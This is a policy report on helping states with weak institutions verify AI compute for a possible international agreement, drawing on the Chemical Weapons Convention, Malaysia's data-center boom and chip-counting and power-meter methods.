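# International assistance for states that lack the capacity to verify AI activity on their territory

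## What a verification treaty asks of a state, and why some states need help

Treaty verification means checking whether states do what they promised in an agreement. In arms control, an international body usually does much of the checking. Governments report to it what they hold, and it sends inspectors to check the reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, works this way, as do the safeguards through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of civilian nuclear material. Researchers have proposed similar checks for advanced artificial intelligence. An AI agreement would have to work in every country with a large AI data center, including those with no AI regulator and hardly any officials who know what happens inside one. Other governments and international bodies could help those countries, as they already do with chemicals and nuclear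 material.

### How a promise between governments reaches a company

A treaty binds governments, but in most countries it does not by itself give the police grounds to arrest anyone or a ministry grounds to demand a company's books. A state therefore needs domestic law before it can make private firms do what a verification treaty requires.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, may never have heard of a company that makes a chemical with both industrial and weapons uses. The company's own government has to find it, so parliament passes a law that makes firms report what they produce. An OPCW checklist for legislators lists this reporting duty as compulsory and names a government office, known as the national authority, as the recipient. The office combines the reports into a declaration to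 the OPCW, a formal account of the facilities and chemicals that the Convention covers. The first declaration is due within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for that state, and new ones are due every year. Inspectors then visit declared plants, and the state has to let them in. They can report any crime they come across, but only a state's own police and courts can prosecute it.

A gap early in this sequence undermines every later step. A government that has never required its companies to report may submit an empty declaration in good faith, and to officials in The Hague it will look the same as one from a country with no chemical industry.

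### Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

OPCW's *Article VII* sets out what the Convention requires states to do at home. It has seven short paragraphs, and four of them create most of the work that a new member faces.

Paragraph 1 requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the Convention forbids to states, and to back the ban with criminal law. The state must also "not permit" forbidden activity in any place under its control. On a strict reading, this requires active prevention, so a government that bans chemical weapons but never looks for them has not done enough. The criminal law has to cover the state's citizens abroad too. Otherwise, as OPCW's *Legal Assistance Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) explains, criminals might escape the Convention by moving themselves or their activities to another state.

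Under paragraph 2, states must cooperate and give each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance". The phrase is vague, but the 2001 article, which raises the idea of an extra protocol on the subject, deals with criminal cases that cross borders, for example when the suspect is in one country and the evidence in another. Help with drafting statutes has a firmer basis in Article VIII. OPCW's *National Implementation Measures (Article VII)* (2015) quotes a passage from that article instructing the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff body, to give member states technical assistance in carrying out the Convention.

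Paragraph 4 obliges each state to name or set up a national authority as the contact point for the OPCW and other members. The OPCW leaves the authority's size and structure to each government. In a country with no chemical weapons and little or no declarable industry, it can be one or two people inside an existing ministry. A country with a large chemical industry may need a standalone agency. The authority doesn't have to do everything itself and can act as a go-between for the departments that hold the relevant powers, such as customs.

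Paragraph 5 obliges states to tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures they have adopted. The OPCW relies on these reports, which can be inconsistent. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) describes states whose latest submissions showed less implementation than their earlier ones. The Secretariat had to contact them to find out which version was right, and it attributed the discrepancies partly to poor knowledge management inside the governments concerned. The laws were probably still in place, but the officials who knew about them had probably changed jobs.

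A few states told the Secretariat that they struggled with too few staff, high turnover, weak institutional memory and limited technical expertise. Help can in principle fix these problems, but lack of capacity is not always the cause. Of the 27 members that had reported no implementing law by July 2025, only nine answered that year's request for an update. A state may fail to answer because its officials are overworked or because its government does not care, and outsiders may struggle to tell which. Naming an office is easier than passing a law. All but one of the 193 members have named one, while only about two-thirds have a law that covers the basics.

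### What there would be to check in AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines an AI chip as a processor that efficiently runs the calculations for developing or using AI, such as Nvidia's H100. Chips sit on circuit boards, the boards go into servers, and the servers are linked into clusters. The paper defines an AI data center as a facility that houses clusters and their supporting equipment. A workload is a program running on a cluster. The most important workload here is a large training run, the long computation in which a new model learns from data.

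*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rules would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but that the dangers are too poorly understood to do so. It therefore uses large training runs as a proxy and proposes checking that AI chips are not being used for them. The first step is to exclude as much computing power ("compute") as possible on the ground that it could not support a large run, which exempts people with personal computers. The second is to check that the remaining compute, which could support a large run, is not being used for one.

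Officials in a host state (the state where a large data center is located, whoever owns it) can find the data center fairly easily, because it is a large building that draws a great deal of electricity. Counting the chips is harder, because it requires access and good records. Working out what the chips have been computing is hardest, because the same hardware can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and the customers will not want outsiders looking at their data.

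Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to turn broad policy goals into concrete claims that someone can check. One such claim might be that no cluster at a given site carried out a training run above a stated size last year. They describe three complementary approaches to checking (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based) and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Anyone training a host state's AI inspectors today would therefore be teaching methods still under development, whereas the OPCW can teach chemists established procedures.

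A chemical plant usually has its equipment, workforce and product in one place. With a data center, a company from one country may own the building, a company from another may operate the machines, and the customer who starts the training run may live on a different continent and never visit. Each of their governments has some authority over its own company or citizen. The owner's government can demand the owner's accounts, and the customer's government can punish the customer if it has a law like the one that paragraph 1 of Article VII requires for citizens abroad. But only the host state can lawfully send officials into the building or let foreign inspectors in. A government that neither built nor uses the data center could therefore still be held responsible for it.

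The United States has been addressing the same split through suppliers. In mid-November 2026, its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Controls like these apply to companies that sell or rent out chips. They require little of the host state, but they also give its officials no new information about the data center.

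### What exists in December 2026

There is no binding international verification of AI. No treaty gives inspectors the right to enter AI data centers or requires states to declare their AI chips.

Most of what exists is talk between Washington and Beijing. At a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. This was a useful step, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen in November that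 AI should not launch major military actions without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how this would work in practice.

Wider agreement looks distant. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported a signing in July, but the signing does not establish that members have agreed to make declarations to the organization and let its staff in, which they must do before it can serve as an inspectorate.

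AI inspectors, AI declarations and duties for host states are therefore all proposals. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are confident that governments can constrain frontier AI (the most advanced systems) in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audit. Even if they are right about the technology, any account of how to help a weak state do its share of verification has to extrapolate from assistance with chemicals and nuclear material, which has a track record.

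### How much one weak host matters

The case for helping weak host states is that developers could otherwise escape an agreement's limits by moving their work there. Suppose thirty states carry out an AI agreement carefully, and a thirty-first hosts a large data center and does nothing. A developer who wants to break the limits can rent machines in the thirty-first state instead of hiding its work in the other thirty. A similar worry, about criminals changing countries, lies behind paragraph 1 of Article VII. The problem is probably worse for AI, because the developer can stay at home while its code and data travel over a network. Once the careful states know that such a place exists, each has to wonder whether its rivals are using it, and restraint at home becomes harder to defend.

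The argument applies only to states with enough chips for the developer to use, though. The exclusion step in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rules out at the start any country whose computing power could not support a large training run. Such a country may want an AI regulator for its own reasons, but the agreement doesn't depend on it having one. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a minimum of legislation even from members with no declarable plant, which makes sense because a small group with modest equipment might make a chemical weapon. Large training runs need a great many chips working together, so an AI agreement could concentrate its help on far fewer states.

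A state's exemption might not last. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, and a site that is too small to matter one year may matter a few years later. Countries also acquire new data centers, so even an exempt state would need someone responsible for spotting large ones under construction and reporting them to the inspectorate.

The need for assistance also depends on whether anyone else can see what the host state misses. If an American company owns the data center and filled it with chips exported under American rules, the US government may well know more about the site than the host government does. The host's weakness then does less damage to the agreement, at least for parties that trust the United States to share what it knows (China might not). The case for assistance is strongest for large sites whose owner and chip supplier are both beyond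 the reach of other parties to the agreement, so its value depends heavily on how many such sites there are.

### Four kinds of help

Legal assistance helps a state pass a workable law. On request, the OPCW's Secretariat reviews a state's draft or existing legislation and advises whether it meets the Convention's requirements. It also tries to persuade officials to support legislation, because a foreign lawyer can draft a good bill in weeks but cannot make a busy parliament vote on it. The OPCW reported that in the year to July 2025 it ran a programme for four decision-makers from a single state, which stressed why legislation mattered and gave them practical advice on arguing for a draft bill at home.

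Technical help gives officials the skills and tools to use the law. Thousands of people have attended OPCW courses, workshops and meetings since 1997, and the OPCW has gradually shifted their focus from writing legislation towards laboratory analysis and customs work. The AI equivalent might be teaching an official to compare a data center's chip inventory with its purchase records. Trained staff take their expertise with them when they leave, so an authority of two people loses half of its expertise when one resigns.

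Money is the third kind. It pays for salaries, travel and equipment, and without it officials may have no job to return to after training. Money can buy equipment much faster than expertise. A donor can ship computers to a ministry in a month, but a specialist in AI hardware may prefer to work for a data center at several times the pay.

The fourth is substitution, in which outsiders do the work for the state. The inspectorate's staff might count the chips, a neighboring government might lend experts, or a contractor might keep the national register. Substitution is quick, and for AI it may be unavoidable in the early years because so few people anywhere could do the job. However, the host state learns little from it and still has to provide the legal authority. Outsiders can draft the ban, inspect the site and analyze the logs, but the state's own parliament has to enact the ban, and its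 courts have to try anyone accused of breaking it on the state's territory.

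## Which states host large AI data centers without an AI regulator

Malaysia is the clearest example of a state that hosts large AI data centers and has no AI regulator. Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Brazil have large projects under way, but their officials' powers over AI are less clear. There is little evidence about other countries outside the United States, China and the European Union. An AI agreement might therefore begin by helping only a few host states, but companies are building so quickly that the list could change within a year.

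### Where the large sites are

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the world's largest AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 99 sites, more of them in the United States than in any other country. The Singapore-based company DayOne owns two of the sites, both in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts the larger of the two at 473 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. Its chips have about as much computing power as 584,000 Nvidia H100s. That is two-fifths of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known site in the world, so an AI agreement could hardly exempt the campus as too small to matter. It is unclear whether a network joins the campus's buildings, because Epoch AI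 counts neighboring buildings as one data center either way.

The campus had about 50 MW at the end of 2024, 240 MW in January 2026 and 473 MW by October. A government that surveyed its data centers every two years could have missed nearly all of this growth.

Property consultants report more capacity because they also count data centers that do ordinary work, such as hosting online shops and social media. Three firms roughly agree on how much capacity exists in Johor, but their figures for future capacity differ widely. Cushman & Wakefield found 1,110 MW operating in the first half of 2026, with 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned (Yaacob, 2026, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*). Knight Frank has the same operating figure but a pipeline of 8,542 MW (EdgeProp.my, *Johor leads Asia Pacific data centre pipeline*). JLL counted 1,800 MW under construction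 in Johor Bahru, the state capital, about three times what Cushman & Wakefield found in the whole state (Ong, 2026, *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*).

In the UAE, the main site is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists no operating capacity, but its latest satellite image dates from November 2025. Epoch AI expected the first 200 MW in December 2026 and projects 1,000 MW for early 2028, which would give the site more computing power than any data center has today. The 1,000 MW figure is a guess, because it depends on buildings that showed no sign of construction in that image.

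DayOne is also expanding on Batam, an Indonesian island close to Singapore. DayOne lists 34 MW delivered at its first campus there. It has secured a grid connection of about 450 MW for a second campus, according to Converge Digest's *Singapore’s DayOne accelerates growth with US$4.5 billion raise*. In Brazil, the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is backing a campus in the state of Ceará. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives its size as 200 MW at first and close to 1,000 MW over time.

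| Host state and site | Operating (MW) | Under construction or planned (MW) | Owner | Operator | Main users | Public body with legal power over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia: all of Johor | 1,110 | 602 under construction, 2,486 planned | Many, including DayOne and YTL | Many | About half of national capacity serves China, by industry estimates | None yet; bill due by early 2027 |
| Malaysia: DayOne Nusajaya (part of Johor) | 473 | None listed | DayOne; chip owner unknown | DayOne runs the site | Unknown | As above |
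| Indonesia: DayOne, Batam | 34 | About 450 (grid connection) | DayOne | DayOne runs the sites | Unknown | Unconfirmed |
| UAE: Stargate UAE | 0 in November 2025 | 200 due December 2026, 1,000 by early 2028 | G42 (chips: likely) | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | Unconfirmed |
| Brazil: Ceará | None confirmed | 200 at first, close to 1,000 later | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | ByteDance (likely) | Unconfirmed |

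Verification requires a regulator that can demand a data center's records and punish a refusal. A government can have an AI strategy, or even a minister for AI, without having such a regulator. No Malaysian AI law gives any office those powers yet. Indonesia, the UAE and Brazil are candidates for assistance until someone establishes what their officials can do.

Thailand may belong on the list too. The US chip restrictions of November 2026 covered it along with Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). But 23.3% of the rentable data center space in Bangkok was empty in Knight Frank's survey, against 0.7% in Johor, so there is less sign of high demand there. Knight Frank's *Data Centre Atlas 2026* (2026) also covers Nairobi, Lagos, Riyadh and Querétaro in Mexico. Inclusion shows that a city has a data center market, which is weak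 evidence that it has enough AI chips for a large training run.

### Owners, operators and tenants

Different companies often own, operate and use the same data center. Tenants rent either space for their own machines or time on the operator's.

The Abu Dhabi technology company G42 is the builder and landlord of Stargate UAE, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, according to *OpenAI*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory. The US government has authority over both operators and over Nvidia, the chip supplier, so it could learn about the site without Emirati help. It has less power over ByteDance in Ceará, and the Chinese government is probably better placed to question the company about its activity there.

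A dispute in Johor shows that the data center company, the chip operator and the customer can all be different. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data center of YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, as Tan noted in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed helped to get around American export controls. Megaspeed denies doing so.

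The word "tenant" covers two different relationships here. Speedmatrix rented from YTL, so there should be a lease, and a visiting official could find out which machines were Speedmatrix's. If the report is right, Alibaba was a customer of Speedmatrix and could have used the chips from China without signing anything with YTL or sending anyone to Johor.

The Malaysian government keeps records of data center operators and tenants. On November 24, 2026, the trade ministry cited the national investment board's records in stating that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was neither an operator nor a tenant of any data center in Malaysia. It could not have given the same assurance about a remote customer, because Malaysian rules do not require data centers to disclose their end users (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). People in the industry told Teoh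 that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, but this is an informed guess, and the government has no register to check it against.

DayOne's strategy is to link Singapore, Johor and Batam into one regional platform. If customers can move work between the sites, a Malaysian official and an Indonesian official could each keep accurate records and still miss a training run that started in one country and finished in the other.

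### What existing agencies can see

Malaysia has no AI regulator, but its government knows quite a lot about the country's data centers. Several offices hold this information, which they collected for other reasons.

Electricity records are the best starting point for identifying which states host large AI data centers. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters that the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). This is more than fifteen times the capacity that the industry reports today, partly because only 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating. Companies may also reserve more power than they expect to use. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators do this to lock in the price, and that the profit can outweigh the penalty for leaving the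 power unused. Meter readings from working sites would therefore be a better guide than contracts, though they would show only that a site is busy, not what it is computing.

Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips. Customs officers see shipments arrive, and there is ordinary import paperwork, but nobody has to explain in advance who will use the chips or where. The limits of these records became obvious in November 2026, when the trade ministry began checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) describes a review that would also cover chips passing through the country. An up-to-date register of chips would have let the government answer much of this question by counting.

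The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) probably knows the most about the country's data centers. It handles investment approvals, holds records of operators and tenants, and maps facilities across the country, according to EdgeProp.my's *Malaysia’s data-centre footprint expands as cloud and AI investments deepen across Asean* (2025). It can also reach the whole industry. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry had MIDA tell every data center operator not to host, lease to or serve them. But MIDA exists to attract investment, so it has a reason to keep data center owners happy.

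Telecom and data-protection offices are less help in verifying AI activity. A telecom regulator may know which cables serve a site and how much traffic they carry, but the traffic is normally encrypted. A data-protection office can ask whether a company handles personal data lawfully, but a model can be dangerous without containing any. Malaysia may expand the data-protection role, however. It plans a national data commission with enforcement powers over personal data, AI and other sensitive information, according to The Star's *Govt examining two acts to establish national data commission, says Gobind* (2026).

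None of these agencies routinely sees what remote customers run, although an agreement that limits training runs depends on that information. The closest record is the operator's log of which customer used which machines and when. Even the operator may not know what a customer's program did, especially if it rents out whole machines and leaves the customer to manage them.

Nvidia may know more about the customers of Johor's data centers than the Malaysian government does. According to Teoh, Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. To comply with that cap, a partner has to work out which of its customers are Chinese. Company files in Johor therefore contain this information, at least in rough form, but Malaysia has not required anyone to hand it over.

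### Malaysia's 2025 permit rule

Malaysia's first serious attempt to control AI chips covered chips leaving the country. On July 14, 2025, following pressure from Washington, the trade ministry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit. MITI's *Export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin* (2025) described the permit requirement as closing "regulatory gaps" while the government considered adding such chips to its permanent list of controlled goods.

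The rule took effect the same day because it needed no new law. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 already controlled goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and Section 12 is a catch-all for goods not on the official list. Anyone who knows or suspects that an unlisted item will serve a forbidden purpose must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it. The Strategic Trade Secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit.

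Malaysia's use of an older law to control AI chip exports left the rule's scope unclear. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), an analysis by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, notes that the act defines the forbidden purposes in terms of weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to such weapons does not have to notify anyone. The rule might therefore not cover a company sending chips abroad to train a commercial chatbot, although the ministry had announced that all exports of these chips needed a permit. The firm left open whether officials would insist on notification anyway. It also noted that the legal text covers powerful AI chips from any country, while the announcement mentioned only American ones.

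The episode is fairly encouraging about Malaysia's administrative capacity. Officials found a usable statute, added technical thresholds for the chips and assigned the work to an existing office, so assistance would not need to cover the basics of permitting. Intentional violations carry fines of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million) for companies and up to ten years in prison for individuals.

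But the rule covers only chips leaving the country. Officials with no count of the chips that came in will struggle to notice when some are gone, and the rule relies on exporters to report their own suspicions, which smugglers won't do. The rule also doesn't cover remote use. Alibaba could train a model in Johor without taking any chips out, and even if the permit system worked perfectly, the government wouldn't learn from it who was using the chips that stayed.

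Malaysian ministers began to address this in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers, and that applicants planning to build one would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processors (the usual type of AI chip) they were bringing in. This would give Malaysia the beginnings of a chip register. As Johari described it, though, the disclosure applies to planned data centers, so the 55 already running would need a separate rule.

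The Digital Ministry is meanwhile drafting a separate AI Governance Bill, which it expects to put before parliament by the first quarter of 2027 (The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026)). According to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026), the bill would regulate AI systems and the people who develop and deploy them. A landlord like YTL neither develops nor deploys AI when it rents out data center space. Malaysia could well end up with one ministry counting chips, another supervising AI products, and nobody responsible for asking which customers used the chips for a large training run.

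### Is it capacity or will?

These gaps may exist because Malaysia lacked the capacity to do better, or because it preferred not to know what its data centers were doing. Assistance can fix a lack of capacity, but a government that doesn't want to know can accept training courses and carry on as before.

Malaysia has a large incentive not to examine what its data centers are used for. Data centers made up 0.4% of the investment it approved in 2021 and 43.9% in the first half of 2026. Approvals since 2021 total 385.7 billion ringgit, or about $92 billion, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the regional economic monitoring body AMRO, describes the financial incentives the government has used to encourage the boom. Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions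 to the test* (2026) attributes part of Southeast Asia's appeal to its readiness to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Requiring data centers to name their Chinese customers would put that appeal at risk.

A government may also be an investor in the data centers on its territory. Indonesia's state investment fund bought into DayOne in the company's latest funding round, according to News Hub Asia's *DayOne Data Centers Announces Final Closing of its Series C Equity Financing*. Indonesian inspectors on Batam would therefore be checking a company in which their own state has invested. That doesn't prove they would be lenient, but other parties to an agreement could reasonably question their impartiality.

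What officials did is better evidence than motive alone. On November 10, 2026, Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had formally asked. Two days later he gave a legal reason, saying that if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". By November 19, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the meantime, Parliament had passed no new law, but the United States had announced tighter chip controls.

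The speed of the reversal suggests that a lack of will was a large part of the problem, but it isn't conclusive. Johari's legal point concerned chips that stay in Malaysia, and investigators could be looking for illegal exports, which existing law does cover. He was also still asking for shipping manifests that would show who had re-exported what, and said that Malaysia could not simply accuse people. He might have said this to protect the industry or because he had no evidence.

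Singapore's experience suggests that some of Malaysia's difficulty comes from evidence being scattered across countries, a problem that better Malaysian officials would not solve. Singapore has one of the most capable governments in the region, yet its authorities said they had received limited information or assistance from their American counterparts in a 2025 probe into Megaspeed and other companies.

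No treaty obliged Malaysia to find out what Alibaba was computing, and American export controls are US law. Malaysia's record so far is therefore evidence of how it behaves without an obligation. It might still honor an agreement it had signed, even if it declines to enforce a rival power's trade policy against its own investors.

One way to tell whether a gap reflects a lack of will or a lack of capacity is to look at what closing it would require. Making data centers report their main customers requires a form, a deadline and a fine, which a government that wrote the 2025 permit rule could easily manage. Malaysia had not done this by late 2026, which suggests a lack of will. Finding out whether a customer's program was a large training run requires specialists and methods that hardly any government has, so failure there suggests a lack of capacity. By this test Malaysia has both problems,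 and the reporting requirement should come first, because specialists are of little use without a list of customers to investigate.

Malaysian data center owners who need loans may start to want a government that can vouch for them. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers in the country had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington, and one said that no lender would finance a company under American investigation. The United States is also planning to restrict its companies from building data centers abroad, which the research firm Kenanga estimates could affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline. Losing American projects could make Malaysia more eager to reassure Washington, or less willing to question its remaining Chinese customers because it would need their business more.

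## The tasks and skills a small national authority needs to verify AI compute

Verifying AI compute involves eight tasks, and most of them need skills that a customs service, tax office or electricity regulator already has. The exception is working out what the chips have been computing, which needs scarce AI specialists and methods that are mostly still being researched. A small national authority could do a useful share of the work with about nine people, as long as the treaty doesn't require someone at every site around the clock.

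| Task | Input | Output | Main skill | Who else could do it | Usable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find facilities | Electricity accounts, permits, satellite images | List of candidate sites | Data analysis | Imagery firms, inspectorate | Yes, above about 10 MW |
| Register them | Company filings, leases, import papers | Register of owners, operators, customers and chips | Record-keeping | A contractor can build the database | Yes |
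| Check chip numbers | Register, purchase records, serial numbers | Count, with mismatches noted | Auditing, basic hardware knowledge | Private auditors, other states | Yes |
| Check power and cooling | Meter readings, equipment lists | Plausible range for the number of chips | Electrical engineering | Utility engineers, consultants | Yes, as a rough check |
| Examine workloads | Usage logs, bills, interviews | Estimate of each large customer's computing | Experience of running AI clusters | Inspectorate's specialists | Logs and interviews only |
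| Protect trade secrets | Companies' confidential data | Secure storage, rules on access | Information security | Consultants can design the system | Yes for records, barely for AI models |
| Accompany inspectors | Notice of a visit | Access and an agreed record | Diplomacy, knowledge of the site | Nobody outside the state | Yes |
| Resolve discrepancies | Mismatches, tips, missed reports | Explanation, correction or prosecution | Investigation, judgment | Outsiders can advise | Yes |

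### Finding and registering sites

Koopmanschap and Barten show in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that data centers get harder to detect as they shrink. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW day and night, and its cooling plant is conspicuous on a building of that size. A site with a tenth of that computing power has chillers that look like those of a hotel or hospital, and one with a hundredth fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The paper puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, but this estimate rests on one image-reading program, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

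The host government can ask the utility for a list of every customer that draws more than, say, 5 MW at a steady rate through the night, whereas foreign analysts have to start from satellite images. The list will include cold stores, factories and cryptocurrency mines, so somebody has to look at each site. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Diesel generators usually need an air-quality permit, which often gives their number and size.

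Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The database concentrates on the largest sites and depends on what local governments publish, so a determined host government should be able to cover its own territory much more completely.

An authority that visits only the sites companies have told it about can miss the ones that matter most. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its early focus on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons program (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the paper that makes this point, describes methods for enforcing American export controls that could be ready within about a year. Most of these methods would also suit a host state.

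Registering the sites is mostly clerical work. According to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the British national authority collects information from about 350 organizations a year through a secure online database. An AI authority would have fewer companies to deal with (Malaysia has 55 operating data centers), but its register would go out of date faster because operators keep adding chips.

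The difficult part of registration is finding out who owns or controls a company. The authority can buy access to commercial databases that trace shareholders and directors across borders, so it doesn't need its own specialists in corporate ownership. Avellar and Grunewald warn that these services are only as good as their data, and that a sophisticated buyer can evade them by using a front company.

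### Counting the chips

Site visits are the most reliable way to check a company's chip numbers, and they need no new technology. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then visit, read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and compare them with the inventory. They photograph what they find and write a report listing any mismatches. An experienced customs officer or warehouse auditor could probably learn to do this in a few weeks.

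The harder skill is noticing when a company has staged the evidence. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read the stickers would have counted every server as present. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking the credentials of everyone present, looking for tampered labels and testing that the equipment works. A stronger test is to power on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key, but this takes more time and requires a trained technician.

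Some alternatives to site visits require less travel. In a live video tour, an auditor can tell staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes a prerecorded or AI-generated video harder to pass off as real. The authority could also pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to a government office. This shouldn't disrupt the data center much, because operators already swap out faulty chips. A small authority would need only a secure storeroom and someone who can spot a fake chip.

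Location checks based on response times are better left to chip manufacturers. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Nvidia is developing a version, and Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of such servers. A small state would have little reason to build its own. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip.

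Even the US agency that enforces chip export controls can't do all this with its own staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald still expect a shortfall. They want accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet. If one is set up, a host state could hire the same auditors, although it would need enough expertise of its own to judge the quality of their work.

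### What a power meter can reveal

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes looking for undeclared chips by comparing a data center's expected and actual power draw. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a site draws 100 MW. Part of that runs cooling and other support equipment, so an official divides by an overhead factor of 1.25, which leaves 80 MW for computing. If each chip and its share of the server use 1.4 kW, the site is running about 57,000 chips.

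Both assumptions are reasonable for a site full of H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the overhead factor at around 1.3, and its methodology page uses 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for an H100, by 1.82 to cover the rest of the system, giving 1.27 kW. Adding the 14% that the methodology page allows for other computing equipment brings the total to 1.45 kW.

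The answer is still imprecise. If the 1.4 kW figure is off by 10% in either direction, the estimate could be anywhere from 52,000 to 63,500 chips. If the overhead factor could also be anywhere between 1.2 and 1.4, the range widens to between 46,000 and 66,000. Three thousand undeclared chips would add only about 5 MW to the meter reading, which the operator could blame on hot weather. The meter also wouldn't detect chips that are switched off.

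The official also needs to know which chips are on the site. By Epoch AI's conversion factors, Nvidia's GB200 servers use about 2.1 kW per chip, so the same 80 MW would run only about 38,000 chips, but each would do far more computing per watt than an H100. An official who assumed that DayOne Nusajaya's 473 MW all powered H100s would estimate 338,000 chips, while Epoch AI puts the site's computing power at 584,000 H100-equivalents.

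The treaty's compute limit determines whether a few thousand hidden chips matter. In three months, 5,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. Two set the limit at 10²⁵ or lower, so the hidden chips could exceed it. The other two set it at 10²⁷, which would take more than 160,000 H100s over the same period, and a power check should detect a discrepancy of that size. A low limit therefore makes physical chip counts much more important, and host states would need more inspectors.

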